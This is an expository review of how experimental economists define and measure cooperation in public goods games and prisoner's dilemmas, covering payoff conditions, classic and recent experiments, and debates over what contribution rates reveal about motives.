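# Cooperation Measured as Contributions in Prisoner's Dilemmas and Public Goods Games

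## What a social dilemma is and what counts as cooperation in it

Experimental economists and many psychologists measure cooperation by what people do with money in games. In the public goods game, each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a shared account. The experimenter increases the amount in the account and divides it equally among everyone, including those who put in nothing. The prisoner's dilemma is a similar game for two people, who each have two options. For both games, researchers report a cooperation rate, which is either the average share of the money contributed or the share of people who took the cooperative option. They have used these rates to argue about whether people are selfish, and they now also report them for language models and other AI systems.

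### Some game theory

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the options open to each, and a rule that fixes each player's payoff for every combination of choices. In a laboratory, the payoff is usually cash. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of the experiments, describes a simple case. Four students get $5 each, and each privately puts between $0 and $5 into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally among them.

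A student who contributes a dollar turns it into two but gets only 50 cents back, losing 50 cents however much the others put in. Contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the option that pays a player most whatever everyone else does. If all four students follow it, each ends up with $5. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. If all four had contributed everything, each would have ended up with $10. That would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, but no student can bring it about alone.

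The students in this example play once, so it is a one-shot game. In a repeated game, players go through several rounds, and a choice in one round can affect what the others do in later ones. An option that dominates within a single round may therefore be a poor choice over the whole series.

### The definition of a social dilemma

The definition that researchers still cite comes from a psychologist's review article, *Social Dilemmas* by Dawes (1980). A situation is a social dilemma if each person gets a higher payoff for defecting (the uncooperative choice) than for cooperating, no matter what the others do, and yet all of them are better off if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. In symbols, let D(k) be the payoff to a defector when k of the N players cooperate, and C(k) the payoff to a cooperator when k players cooperate, counting that one. Then:

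- D(k) > C(k + 1) for every k from 0 to N − 1
- C(N) > D(0)

One example in the review is a five-player "give some" game. Each player either keeps $8 or has the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. Players end up with $8 each if everyone keeps and $12 each if everyone gives. A lone keeper gets $20, and a lone giver gets nothing. Whatever the others do, a player earns $8 more by keeping than by giving.

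The definition compares each person's payoff only with what that person would have got otherwise. Dawes wanted this because payoffs can be hard to compare between people. During a pollution alert, for instance, it is not obvious how to weigh a driver's convenience against the bad air a cyclist breathes.

Other definitions are looser. Weber and Messick quote one from Peter Kollock, on which a social dilemma is any situation "in which individual rationality leads to collective irrationality". The difference matters for games with a threshold, where a group gets a benefit only if enough members contribute, as when supporters of a candidate must turn out to win a vote. If the group is exactly one contributor short, a member who hasn't contributed does better by contributing. Defection therefore doesn't dominate, and the game doesn't meet Dawes's definition, although it may still be hard to get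 people to turn out. Most of the games in the following sections do meet it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the puzzle now called the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave it its name. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both serve a short one. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if both had stayed silent.

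Four payoffs describe the game. R (reward) goes to each player when both cooperate, which here means staying silent. P (punishment) goes to each when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

T > R > P > S.

Defection dominates because T beats R and P beats S, and the players regret it because R beats P.

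Researchers usually also require that 2R > T + S. Without this condition, two players who meet repeatedly could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. If T, R, P and S are 10, 3, 1 and 0, for example, players who alternate average 5 each per round, while players who always cooperate get 3. It would be odd to count the alternating players' defections as a failure to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a slightly weaker condition, that R be at least half of T + S, and credits it to Anatol Rapoport, Albert Chammah and Robert Axelrod.

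### A public goods game with two players

Now take a public goods game with two players, each holding 1 unit, and let them contribute all of it or none. The experimenter multiplies contributions by 1.6 and splits the result, so each unit contributed pays 0.8 to each player. This figure is the marginal per capita return, written m. (The next section gives the payoff formula for any number of players and any contribution.) The first player's payoffs are:

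| | Partner contributes | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player contributes** | R = 1.6 | S = 0.8 |
| **Player keeps** | T = 1.8 | P = 1 |

Two players each have one unit, and each unit contributed to a shared account returns 0.8 to each player. A player who keeps the unit while the partner contributes gets 1.8 (T), and the partner gets 0.8 (S). Each player gets 1.6 if both contribute (R) and 1 if both keep their units (P). These payoffs have the order a prisoner's dilemma requires, T > R > P > S, and 2R is greater than T + S (3.2 against 2.6).

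Replacing 0.8 with a general value m gives T = 1 + m, R = 2m, P = 1 and S = m. Keeping dominates if m is below 1, and joint contribution beats joint keeping if m is above 1/2. The turn-taking condition, 4m > 1 + 2m, also reduces to m > 1/2, so any m between 1/2 and 1 meets all three conditions. For N players the range is 1/N to 1, which Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues use to define a "cooperation problem" in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*.

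Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, call the public goods game a generalised prisoner's dilemma because it allows more players and partial contributions. But the standard public goods game is narrower in one respect, because a player loses the same amount by contributing whatever the others do. In the game above, that loss is 0.2 whether the partner contributes (1.8 − 1.6) or not (1 − 0.8). In many prisoner's dilemmas, the loss depends on what the partner does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player loses 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and 1 by cooperating with a defector, so the loss a player expects depends on their guess about the partner. If people in the standard public goods game give more when they expect others to give more, the reason cannot be a change in how much they lose by contributing.

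### Cooperation as an act

In all these games, cooperation is the action that benefits the group but lowers the payoff of the person who takes it. The definition does not depend on the person's motive. Akdeniz and van Veelen use "cooperation" for behaviour that benefits someone else, and keep "altruism" for a willingness to give up payoffs for another's benefit.

Contributions appeal to experimenters because they are numbers that nobody has to interpret. Expressed as a share of the endowment (the money a player can divide), they can be compared across groups, countries and years, provided the payoffs are similar. Contributing also costs the player money, unlike ticking "I am a helpful person" on a questionnaire. Participants can feel that cost keenly. Dawes recounts a one-shot experiment with groups of eight in which defecting paid each person $8 more than cooperating. Some participants wept,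 and some asked to leave by the back door to avoid the people who had double-crossed them.

The definition also lets researchers who disagree about why people contribute use the same data. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, think that much of what people contribute reflects confusion about the game, while Akdeniz and van Veelen think that a sizable share of people are not simply selfish. Both pairs count a costly contribution as cooperation.

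The definition does not specify what players want. The payoffs in a social dilemma are sums of money, and people may care about other things. Dawes gives the example of a choice between $500 for yourself with nothing for a friend, and $498 for each of you. Few people would take the $500. Similarly, in the two-player game above, contributing costs 0.2 and gives the partner 0.8. A player who values the partner's earnings at more than a quarter of their own would therefore prefer to contribute regardless of what the partner does, and so does not face a dilemma even though the money payoffs form one.

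### Four causes of the same contribution

Bolton, Brandts and Katok (1999), in *How Strategy Sensitive are Contributions*, break the argument for free-riding (contributing nothing and sharing in the benefit) into three steps. The player prefers more money to less, can work out which action brings the most, and then takes that action. Anyone who contributes in a one-shot game has departed from at least one of these steps. In a repeated game, a contributor may have followed all three, because contributing now could bring more money in later rounds. More than one of these four broad causes can operate in the same person.

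A player who cooperates out of concern for others gives up money because someone else gains from it. In its simplest form, this concern does not depend on what the partner does, so a player who puts enough weight on the partner's earnings contributes whether the partner is generous or stingy.

*Matching others.* The player is willing to contribute only if the others do. This could come from a dislike of unequal earnings, since keeping while the partner contributes leaves the player with 1.8 and the partner with 0.8, or from a felt obligation to return a favour. Bolton and colleagues tried to separate the two motives by running a version in which the partner had no choice and the payoffs were the same as if the partner had contributed. A player who wants to return a favour has none to return in this version, while a player who cares about how the money is divided should behave as before. Their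 results favoured the explanation based on how the money is divided.

*Strategic self-interest.* In a repeated game, a player who wants only money may contribute to keep the others contributing. Suppose two players in the game above both contribute until one of them keeps, and from then on both keep. The player who keeps first gains 0.2 in that round (1.8 instead of 1.6) and loses 0.6 in every later round (1 instead of 1.6). If there is always a probability p of another round, the expected loss is 0.6p/(1 − p), so contributing earns at least as much as keeping when p is at least 1/4. If the players know which round is last, a selfish player keeps in that round because contributing cannot influence anything afterward. Contributing in the second-to-last round then cannot change what happens in the last, so a selfish player keeps there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.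 Burton-Chellew and Guérin rely on this backward induction when they describe zero as the selfish choice in their nine-round game. It assumes that all the players are selfish and know that the others are too. A selfish player who believes that the others will match contributions may still have reason to give in the early rounds.

A player may contribute by mistake, after misreading the instructions or failing to see that keeping the money pays more. Andreoni (1995) points out in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* that the selfish choice is to contribute zero and nobody can contribute less, so a selfish player who makes a mistake can only give too much, and the errors do not cancel out. A group choosing amounts at random would contribute about half of its money on average, which is in the middle of the 40% to 60% that Ledyard gives as the usual result. A contribution rate near one half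 is therefore weak evidence of goodwill, though this does not show that people choose at random. Later sections describe experiments that try to measure the error directly.

Economists resolve this ambiguity the other way in market experiments. Ledyard notes that if a seller in a laboratory market offers a unit for less than it cost, that is either an error or an act of altruism, and "We generally treat it as a mistake." Both the seller's offer and the public goods contribution lose money for the person who makes them and make money for someone else.

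### From the act to the motive

Papers often start by measuring the act of contributing and end by attributing it to one of the four causes. Sometimes the definition of cooperation already includes the cause. *Benevolent Characteristics Promote Cooperative Behaviour among Humans* (2014) defines cooperation as bearing a personal cost "in order to increase the welfare of the group", which makes the purpose part of the definition. By that definition, a participant who contributed everything because they misunderstood the payoffs did not cooperate, but they would still have the highest possible cooperation score in the data.

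Wang and Liu (2025), in *The impact of unfairness experience on cooperative behavior*, describe cooperation as a choice that "suppresses short-term self-interest", and write that a person's contribution "directly indexes their cooperation intensity". A contribution can measure suppressed self-interest only if the contributor knew which choice would earn them the most. Participants had to answer two questions about the payoffs before the first game. That helps, but someone can work out what a given pair of contributions would earn without noticing that contributing zero always earns more. In the main task, the experimenters also set the partner's contribution equal to the participant's own without telling the participants, so each yuan contributed brought back 1.5. Anyone who guessed this rule could have contributed everything purely out of self-interest, because doing so would have earned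 them the most.

Other papers use adjectives that imply a motive. *Mouse-tracking as a tool for investigating strategic behavior in Public Goods Game* (2025) used the game to assess people's inclination toward "cooperative or egoistic free-riding behavior". "Egoistic" describes a person's character, and it may not fit someone who keeps their tokens because they expect everyone else to do so. *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network* (2015) has altruism in its title, but the researchers recorded how many of 10 tokens a student invested in a joint project. An encyclopedia entry on *Defection* defines the term without reference to motive, as an action that can raise an individual's payoff but leads to a socially inefficient outcome, though its list of synonyms includes "selfish" and "exploitative".

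Even Andreoni, who set out to separate the causes of contributing, uses "cooperation" in two senses. The summary of the 1995 paper attributes about half of "all cooperation" to people who understand free-riding and contribute out of some form of kindness. Here cooperation means the act of contributing, whatever the reason. Two pages later, Andreoni warns that contributions due to confusion "may be mistakenly called cooperation", which makes sense only if the word implies a motive. If it meant only the act, a confused contribution would count as cooperation, and the mistake would be to call it kindness.

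## The linear public goods game: rules, payoffs and usual results

The two-player game in the previous section is the smallest case of the standard public goods game, the linear voluntary contribution mechanism (VCM). Experimenters usually run it with about four people and let them contribute any part of their money. "Linear" means that each member earns the same amount from every token contributed, whether it is the first in the shared account or the last.

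### The payoff formula

Suppose that n players each have an endowment of E tokens, and that player i contributes c of them. That player earns

E − c + m × (total contributions of all n players).

The first part, E − c, is what the player keeps. The rest is the player's return from the shared account, where m is again the marginal per capita return (MPCR).

If a player contributes one more token, the amount kept falls by 1 and the return from the account rises by m, so the player's earnings change by m − 1. When m is below 1, a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do. The same token pays m to each of the n players, so the group's total earnings change by nm − 1. When m is above 1/n, this change is positive, and the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything. The game is a social dilemma when m is between 1/n and 1, because both conditions hold. If m were above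 1, a selfish player would contribute everything, and if m were below 1/n, contributing would reduce the group's total earnings.

A common version has four players, 20 tokens each and m = 0.4, so the dilemma range runs from 0.25 to 1. These are the earnings when each player contributes either everything or nothing:

| Number contributing all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
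|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A contributor who switches to free-riding always gains 12 tokens (from 32 to 44, for example, or from 8 to 20), because contributors lose 0.6 on each of the 20 tokens they contribute. If only two players contribute, they earn 16 each, less than the 20 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. Contributors earn more than they would under universal free-riding only when there are at least three of them.

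Each token contributed raises the group's total earnings by the same amount (0.6 here), so the share of tokens contributed equals the share of the possible gains that the group obtains. The four players earn 80 in total if they contribute none of their tokens, 104 if they contribute half, and 128 if they contribute all of them. Researchers can therefore use the contribution rate to measure both how much the members gave and how well the group did.

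### What happens in a session

Weimann and colleagues ran an otherwise ordinary session with unusually large groups, linking laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play together. Participants read written instructions and answered questions about the payoff rules. In each of ten rounds, they chose how much of €1.20 to keep and how much to contribute. After each round they saw their own split, the group's average contribution, and their own earnings. They stayed in the same group throughout and knew that the tenth round was the last. The session took about 90 minutes, and participants left with an average of €15.23 in cash.

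A one-shot session can be much shorter. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, had people in groups of four make a single decision, some in a laboratory at the University of Innsbruck and others online. Before they could continue, participants had to enter correctly how much each unit they contributed would take from their private account and how much it would pay each group member. They also guessed the others' average contribution, with a bonus for accuracy. They never met the rest of their group and learned nothing about them before choosing. The session took about 20 minutes and paid around £5.

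In repeated games, the experimenter must also decide whether to keep groups together ("partners") or reshuffle them after each round ("strangers"). Partners might give more, because only they can hope to influence the people they will play with next, but the evidence is mixed. Andreoni tried both in 1988, with groups of five, 50 tokens each and m = 0.5. Ledyard reports that partners' average contribution fell from 24.1 tokens in the first round to 5.8 in the tenth, while strangers' fell from 25.4 to 12.2. Strangers gave more in every round. A later meta-analysis that pooled 711 groups from 27 experiments found higher contributions among partners.

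Small design details make contribution rates from different laboratories hard to compare. Even for a very simple public goods experiment, Ledyard counts at least twelve choices that the designer has to make, including the participants' education, whether they sit face to face, and whether they collect their money in public. For each of the twelve, at least one researcher has found a significant effect on contributions.

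### From telephone calls to computer terminals

The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames began the first systematic series of these experiments in the 1970s. For a study published in 1979, they recruited 256 high school students by telephone and mailed them instructions. An experimenter phoned each student to go over the rules, and phoned again a day or so later to record the student's decision. A token was worth one cent in a private exchange, while the group exchange paid everyone according to the total invested in it. About $5 was at stake. The students put about 57% of their tokens into the group exchange.

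This was far from the zero that economists expected, but the game was not yet linear. In the large groups, total earnings from the group exchange jumped from $54 to $320 when investment reached 8,000 tokens. A student who thought the group was just short of that point could make money by contributing, so contributing nothing was not a dominant strategy. Some students also held enough tokens to reach the threshold alone; excluding them, the contribution rate was 41%. Marwell and Ames also deceived half of the students by telling them they were in groups of 80, when every group had four members. In a follow-up they removed the large jump, and students still contributed about 51%. But the payoffs still rose in steps of 2,000 tokens, so a small contribution could sometimes pay for itself.

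Ledyard writes that experimental economists felt sure the study by the sociologists Marwell and Ames must be flawed. Mark Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott looked for conditions in which the standard prediction would hold, and their main change was to repeat the game. Their groups, mostly of ten people, earned about 50% of the maximum in the first round, much as Marwell and Ames might have expected, but 9% by the fifth.

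Both sides now had evidence, but the experiments differed in too many ways for anyone to tell why their results conflicted. Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas (1984) therefore built the linear game that became the standard design. Students at the University of Arizona played ten rounds at computer terminals in groups of 4 or 10, with m at 0.3 or 0.75.

They had to vary both numbers because group size and m are easy to confuse. If a group grows and the account still pays out the same total for each token, each member's share gets smaller. A fall in contributions could then come from the larger group or from the smaller return. Crossing the two sizes with the two returns separates these explanations. Average contributions over the ten rounds were:

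| | m = 0.3 | m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| **4 players** | 19% | 57% |
| **10 players** | 33% | 59% |

In two of these cells, each cent contributed returns 3 cents to the group as a whole. People contributed 57% of their tokens in the cell with 4 players and m = 0.75, but 33% in the cell with 10 players and m = 0.3, so they evidently cared how much of the 3 cents came back to them.

### The first round and the tenth

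Across all four cells, the students contributed 51% in the first round and 37% in the last. Most of the decline came from the low-return groups, which fell from 43% to 17%, while the high-return groups fell only from 60% to 57%. Students who had played before started at 49% and ended at 30%, compared with 53% and 44% for newcomers.

Later researchers have found the same pattern many times, especially with low returns. In groups of eight with m = 0.25, Weimann and colleagues recorded contributions of 41.8% of the endowment in round 1 and 12.6% in round 10. The "usual" contribution of about half the endowment refers to a one-shot game or the first round of a repeated one. The average over ten rounds is often much lower, and the final-round contribution lower still.

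Contributions also fall in games longer than ten rounds. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran some games for 40 or 60 rounds, with ten players and m = 0.3. Contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8% in the 40-round games. In the 60-round game they started at 51%, even though the participants had already played in several earlier games, and fell to 19.2%. Contributions fell more slowly in longer games, which is a problem for explanations that depend only on how many rounds people have played. Other explanations include learning, strategy and disappointment with the rest of the group.

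Individual players also vary widely around the average. Isaac and colleagues published the choices of three players from the 60-round game. One player's contributions fell slowly, with occasional bursts of giving, another gave little most of the time, and the third swung repeatedly between high and low contributions. Isaac and colleagues suggest that such bursts may be attempts to get others to contribute.

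### The return on a contribution and the size of the group

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups have trouble providing things that benefit all their members, because each member gets only a small part of the benefit from their own contribution. Many social scientists took this to mean that people free-ride more as groups grow. The 1984 results already gave some reason to doubt this, since groups of ten contributed more than groups of four at m = 0.3, although ten people is still a small group.

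Isaac and colleagues ran 87 experiments with 1,908 participants, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Few laboratories could seat 100 people or afford to pay them, so in most of the experiments students logged in over several days and earned up to three points toward their course grade. Groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10 when m was 0.3, but group size made no clear difference when m was 0.75. Raising m from 0.3 to 0.75 made a large difference in the small groups but no clear difference in the large ones.

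The contribution levels are hard to interpret because the computer recorded a zero whenever a student didn't log in for a round. In the groups of 100, students missed roughly 35% to 45% of the decisions in the later rounds, while average contributions were 30% to 40%, so the students who did take part must have given around half of their tokens or more. In groups of four with the low return, the share of missed decisions averaged as much as 60% late in the game. Students who didn't log in may have been free-riding, or they may have forgotten about the experiment. To check the result, Isaac and colleagues brought together 40 people at a time, in two linked laboratories, and paid them in cash. Contributions were even higher than in the corresponding course-credit groups, so the grading scheme did not cause the high contributions in large groups.

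Isaac and colleagues offer an explanation based on how much a contributor needs others to give. Someone who gives one token loses 1 − m on it, so the rest of the group must give (1 − m)/m tokens for that person to earn as much as if nobody had contributed. With m = 0.3, that is 2.33 tokens, or 0.78 from each of the other three members in a group of four, but only about 0.02 from each of the other 99 in a group of 100. A player who hopes that contributing will encourage others to do the same therefore has a much better chance of coming out ahead in the larger group. With m = 0.75, the required amount is small at every group size, which may be why group size mattered so little at that value.

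This account led Isaac and colleagues to try 40-person groups with m = 0.03. For a player who gives one token to break even, each of the others must give 0.83 tokens, slightly more than in the four-person group with m = 0.3. Contributions declined much as in the small groups, as the account implies. It explains contributions in the last round less well, because many people still contribute when there is nobody left to encourage.

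An m of 0.3 is very generous for a group of 100, since a dollar contributed produces $30. Olson had in mind cases where each person's benefit is barely noticeable. Weimann and colleagues tested these directly, with cash payments and returns as low as 0.02:

| Players | m | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
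| 60 | 0.04 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

In the fourth row, where m = 0.02, a person who contributes a euro gets two cents back. These people still contributed almost a third of their money in the first round. Contributions in groups of 100 with m = 0.04 did not differ significantly from those in groups of eight with a return six times as high. But by round 10, the groups with m = 0.02 had come close to what Olson expected.

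Weimann and colleagues think people contribute more when it is more obvious that everyone gains from contributing. They measure this by how far m exceeds 1/n, the value above which the group gains. This gap puts all five rows in the right order, from 0.003 for the group that gave least to 0.125 for the group that gave most. The group's total return per euro, nm, does not, because it is 2 both for the groups of eight and for the groups of 100 with m = 0.02. The fit is a weak test because they devised the measure after seeing these results, but in a second series of experiments it again explained contributions better than the alternatives. It does not easily explain the results for the groups of 40 and 100 that Isaac and colleagues studied, where contributions stayed the same as the gap rose from about 0.28 to about 0.73. Perhaps the effect levels off once the benefit is obvious enough.

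### A higher return when people decide only once

The finding that people contribute more when m is higher was one of the firmest in this field. Ledyard lists the return and communication as the only two influences with strong, replicable effects, and the meta-analysis of 27 experiments also found a significant effect of the return. But nearly all of the evidence came from people who made several decisions.

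Struwe and colleagues tested the effect of the return, m, with people who made just one contribution decision. In their main study, 952 people from the British public and an Austrian university played in groups of four. Two sets of participants had 100 units each, one with m = 0.4 and the other with m = 0.8. For someone who gives everything, the higher return cuts the cost from 60 units to 20 and doubles the benefit to the other three members from 120 units to 240. It also doubles what each member earns if everyone gives everything, from 160 units to 320, so a third set of participants had m = 0.8 and only 50 units, which brings those earnings back to 160.

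Contributions averaged between 40% and 50% of the endowment in every condition. Compared with the low return, the high return lowered contributions by 0.7 percentage points when the endowment stayed the same (95% CI −6.4 to 5.0) and raised them by 4.7 points when it was halved (95% CI −0.9 to 10.3). Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second interval is compatible with a modest increase. In the first round of the 1984 experiments, the high-return groups gave 17 points more than the low-return groups. Struwe and colleagues also asked people to guess others' contributions after the decision instead of before it, in case the question had affected them, and again found no systematic effect. They found the same in a second study with 640 contributors, in which other people also benefited from the account but could not pay into it.

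To explain why the return matters in the first round of a long game but not in a single decision, Struwe and colleagues suggest that people in a repeated game contribute partly to encourage the others, which is more worthwhile when m is high. They also point to expectations. People who expected others to give a lot gave a lot themselves, but those with the high return did not expect more from others than those with the low return did.

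*No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2023), an earlier working paper on the main study, discusses a result that is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. Van den Berg and colleagues (2020) had online participants play repeatedly in groups of three that were reshuffled each round. Average contributions rose from below 40% to almost 70% as m went from 0.4 to 0.7, and the pattern was much the same in the first round. Because the groups were reshuffled, participants had little reason to contribute in order to encourage one another to contribute later. Struwe and colleagues propose that the mere prospect of more rounds may change how people think about the game, but nobody has yet shown this.

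The older evidence also varied more than summaries of it suggest. Ledyard points out that when experienced students played in groups of ten in 1984, those with the low return gave 46% in the first round and those with the high return gave 44%. First-round choices may be a poor guide to how people respond to incentives.

### Talking

Communication has a larger effect than almost anything else. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977) had people in groups of eight each make one choice. When people could discuss the decision, 72% cooperated, compared with 31% when they could not talk or could talk only about something unrelated. In repeated games with m = 0.3, Isaac and Walker found that groups that could talk contributed more than 80% of their endowments on average, without the usual decline.

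In theory, talk should make no difference, because a selfish player can promise to contribute and then keep the money. In an experiment Ledyard describes, Sell and Wilson tested the effect of having people in groups of six announce what they intended to give. Contributions averaged 60% when players neither made announcements nor saw past contributions, compared with 46% when they only saw past contributions. When players made announcements and could later see what each person had given, the average was 59%, but when they made announcements and could not check, it was 34%. Announcements that people could verify therefore only made up for the harm done by seeing how little others gave.

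In Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988), discussion raised cooperation from 37.5% to 78.6% when contributions benefited people's own group, but only from 19.6% to 30.4% when they benefited a similar group in another room. Discussion therefore seems to create obligations among the people who take part. If it worked mainly by reminding people to be generous, it should have helped the strangers in the other room almost as much. In related experiments with groups of fourteen, Orbell and colleagues found evidence that people treated their promises as binding only if everyone in the group had promised, which happened in only about half of the groups.

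### Punishing

Letting players punish one another can also raise contributions. After each round, players see what the others gave and can pay to reduce someone's earnings. Because punishing costs money, a selfish player won't do it in a one-shot game and should not expect other selfish players to do it. But many people do punish free-riders, and groups that can punish often keep contributions high over many rounds.

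Suppose that in the four-player game above, each token spent on punishment takes three from its target. Three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, so the contributors earn 24 each and the free-rider earns 44. If each contributor then spends 2 tokens on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 and ends up with 26, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. A free-rider who expects the same treatment next time therefore has a selfish reason to contribute.

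The punishment also leaves the contributors with 22 tokens each and reduces the group's total from 116 to 92. The group's members contributed 75% of their endowments but obtained only 25% of the possible gain, so once players can punish, a contribution rate no longer measures how well the group did. Punishment is worth its cost if the threat alone keeps people contributing in later rounds, but a study that reports only contributions omits that cost and will make punishment look better than it is.

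Besides using fines, researchers have sustained contributions by letting players express disapproval, passing on advice from earlier participants, and grouping together people who are inclined to contribute.

### Unequal endowments

In most of these experiments, everyone starts with the same amount. Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, collected the original data from 24 published experiments in which some groups had unequal endowments, covering 7,650 participants. Groups with equal endowments contributed 58.6% on average, and unequal groups contributed 45.6%. These levels are high for repeated games, probably because players could punish in about a third of the observations and many experiments had other arrangements meant to encourage contributions.

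Richer members account for most of the difference between equal and unequal groups. Players with more than their group's median endowment gave 43.2% of their own endowment, while the others gave 55.3%, not significantly less than people in equal groups. The gap in giving also grows with inequality. After adjusting for differences between the experiments, Suchon and Théroude estimate that poor players give 56% and rich players 53% in the least unequal groups, compared with 51% and 31% in very unequal ones.

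Richer players can contribute a smaller share of their endowment and still put in more tokens. Someone who gives 43% of 40 tokens contributes about 17, while someone who gives 55% of 10 tokens contributes between 5 and 6. Which player ranks as more cooperative therefore depends on whether contributions are measured as a share of endowment or as a number of tokens. The two measures always give the same ranking when endowments are equal, so the choice doesn't matter in most of the literature.

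Suchon and Théroude explain the pattern by supposing that people care about their own earnings and also want to give about the same share as others. With m = 0.4, giving half of 40 tokens costs 12 tokens and giving half of 10 costs 3, so matching the group's rate is more expensive for the rich. If people mainly wanted to make final earnings more equal, the rich would give the larger share, but they give the smaller one. However, rich and poor players respond differently to greater inequality only after the first round, once they have seen what the rest of the group does.

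## What cooperation rates in prisoner's dilemmas measure

The meaning of a cooperative choice in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how long the game lasts. Some experimenters have each pair play once. Others tell the pair how many rounds they will play, or let a random draw after each round decide whether the game continues. A selfish player who makes no mistakes never cooperates in a one-shot game, but may cooperate often when there are more rounds to come.

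### One-shot games

Cooperation rates in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas vary with the payoffs, which would not happen if everyone were selfish and made no mistakes. Researchers have tried to work out which payoffs matter.

The best-known summary of the payoffs is an index that goes back to Rapoport and Chammah's work in the 1960s:

K = (R − P)/(T − S)

K divides what each player gains when both cooperate rather than both defect by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a milder conflict. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, K is 0.4. In the two-player public goods game described earlier, T − S is always 1, so K equals 2m − 1, which is 0.6 when m is 0.8.

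Quite different games can have the same K. Payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 give a K of 0.4, as do payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the first game, a player loses 1 by cooperating with a cooperator and 2 by cooperating with a defector. In the second, the player loses 2 with a cooperator and 1 with a defector.

Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, measured these two losses separately. Her risk index, (P − S)/P, is the proportional loss from cooperating with a defector, and her temptation index, (T − R)/T, is the proportional loss from cooperating with a cooperator. She combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that risk best explained differences in cooperation rates between one-shot games, while temptation best explained them between games with a known number of rounds. In the 73 games that people played once or with randomly changing partners, cooperation rates were about 2.6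 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the risk index, and temptation made almost no difference.

In the LSE Business Review, Mengel concludes that people usually fail to cooperate because they worry about being exploited, not because they are greedy. Her example is a television game show in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so splitting carries no risk in Mengel's sense, and contestants split surprisingly often.

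But this game isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma, because P equals S. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) noticed that several of Mengel's 73 games had the same problem, and that many others failed the condition 2R > T + S. When they kept only the 36 games that met both conditions, the estimated effect of risk shrank from 2.6 points to about 0.5 and was no longer significant. With so few games, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as Mengel's.

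Gächter and colleagues therefore ran their own experiments, with R fixed at 500 and the other payoffs varied systematically. Some participants played all eight games without learning any results until the end. Another 1,609 people, recruited online, played just one game each. The last three columns of the table show the percentage who cooperated:

| T | P | S | K | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game |
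|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.59 | 49 | 59 | 61 |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.52 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.42 | 36 | 47 | 59 |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.38 | 38 | 40 | 53 |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.24 | 38 | 50 | 47 |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.18 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.16 | 28 | 45 | 56 |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.13 | 28 | 42 | 53 |

Risk had no significant effect in any of the three groups. The gain from mutual cooperation had the most consistent effect. Raising P from 200 to 400, which reduced this gain, lowered average cooperation from 42% to 32% among students and from 59% to 52% among people who played one game. It also doubled the amount a player could lose to a defector, but changes in S alone made little difference, so the added risk probably doesn't explain the drop. Raising T from 600 to 800 lowered the students' cooperation from 41% to 33% but made no difference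 among people who saw only one game. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people notice the temptation more when they can compare it across games.

K predicts these rates moderately well. Cooperation was about 3 points higher for each extra 0.1 of K, but K accounted for only about a quarter of the variation among the 24 rates in the table. Who played and how the game was run mattered at least as much. In the game with T = 800, P = 400 and S = 180, students cooperated half as often as online workers who played only that game.

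Participants also estimated how likely the other person was to cooperate. Among those who played one game, people who were sure the other would cooperate were about 57 percentage points more likely to cooperate than people who were sure the other would defect. A selfish player would ignore this estimate. But most people in this group seem to have expected the other player to pick the option labeled "A", regardless of the payoffs.

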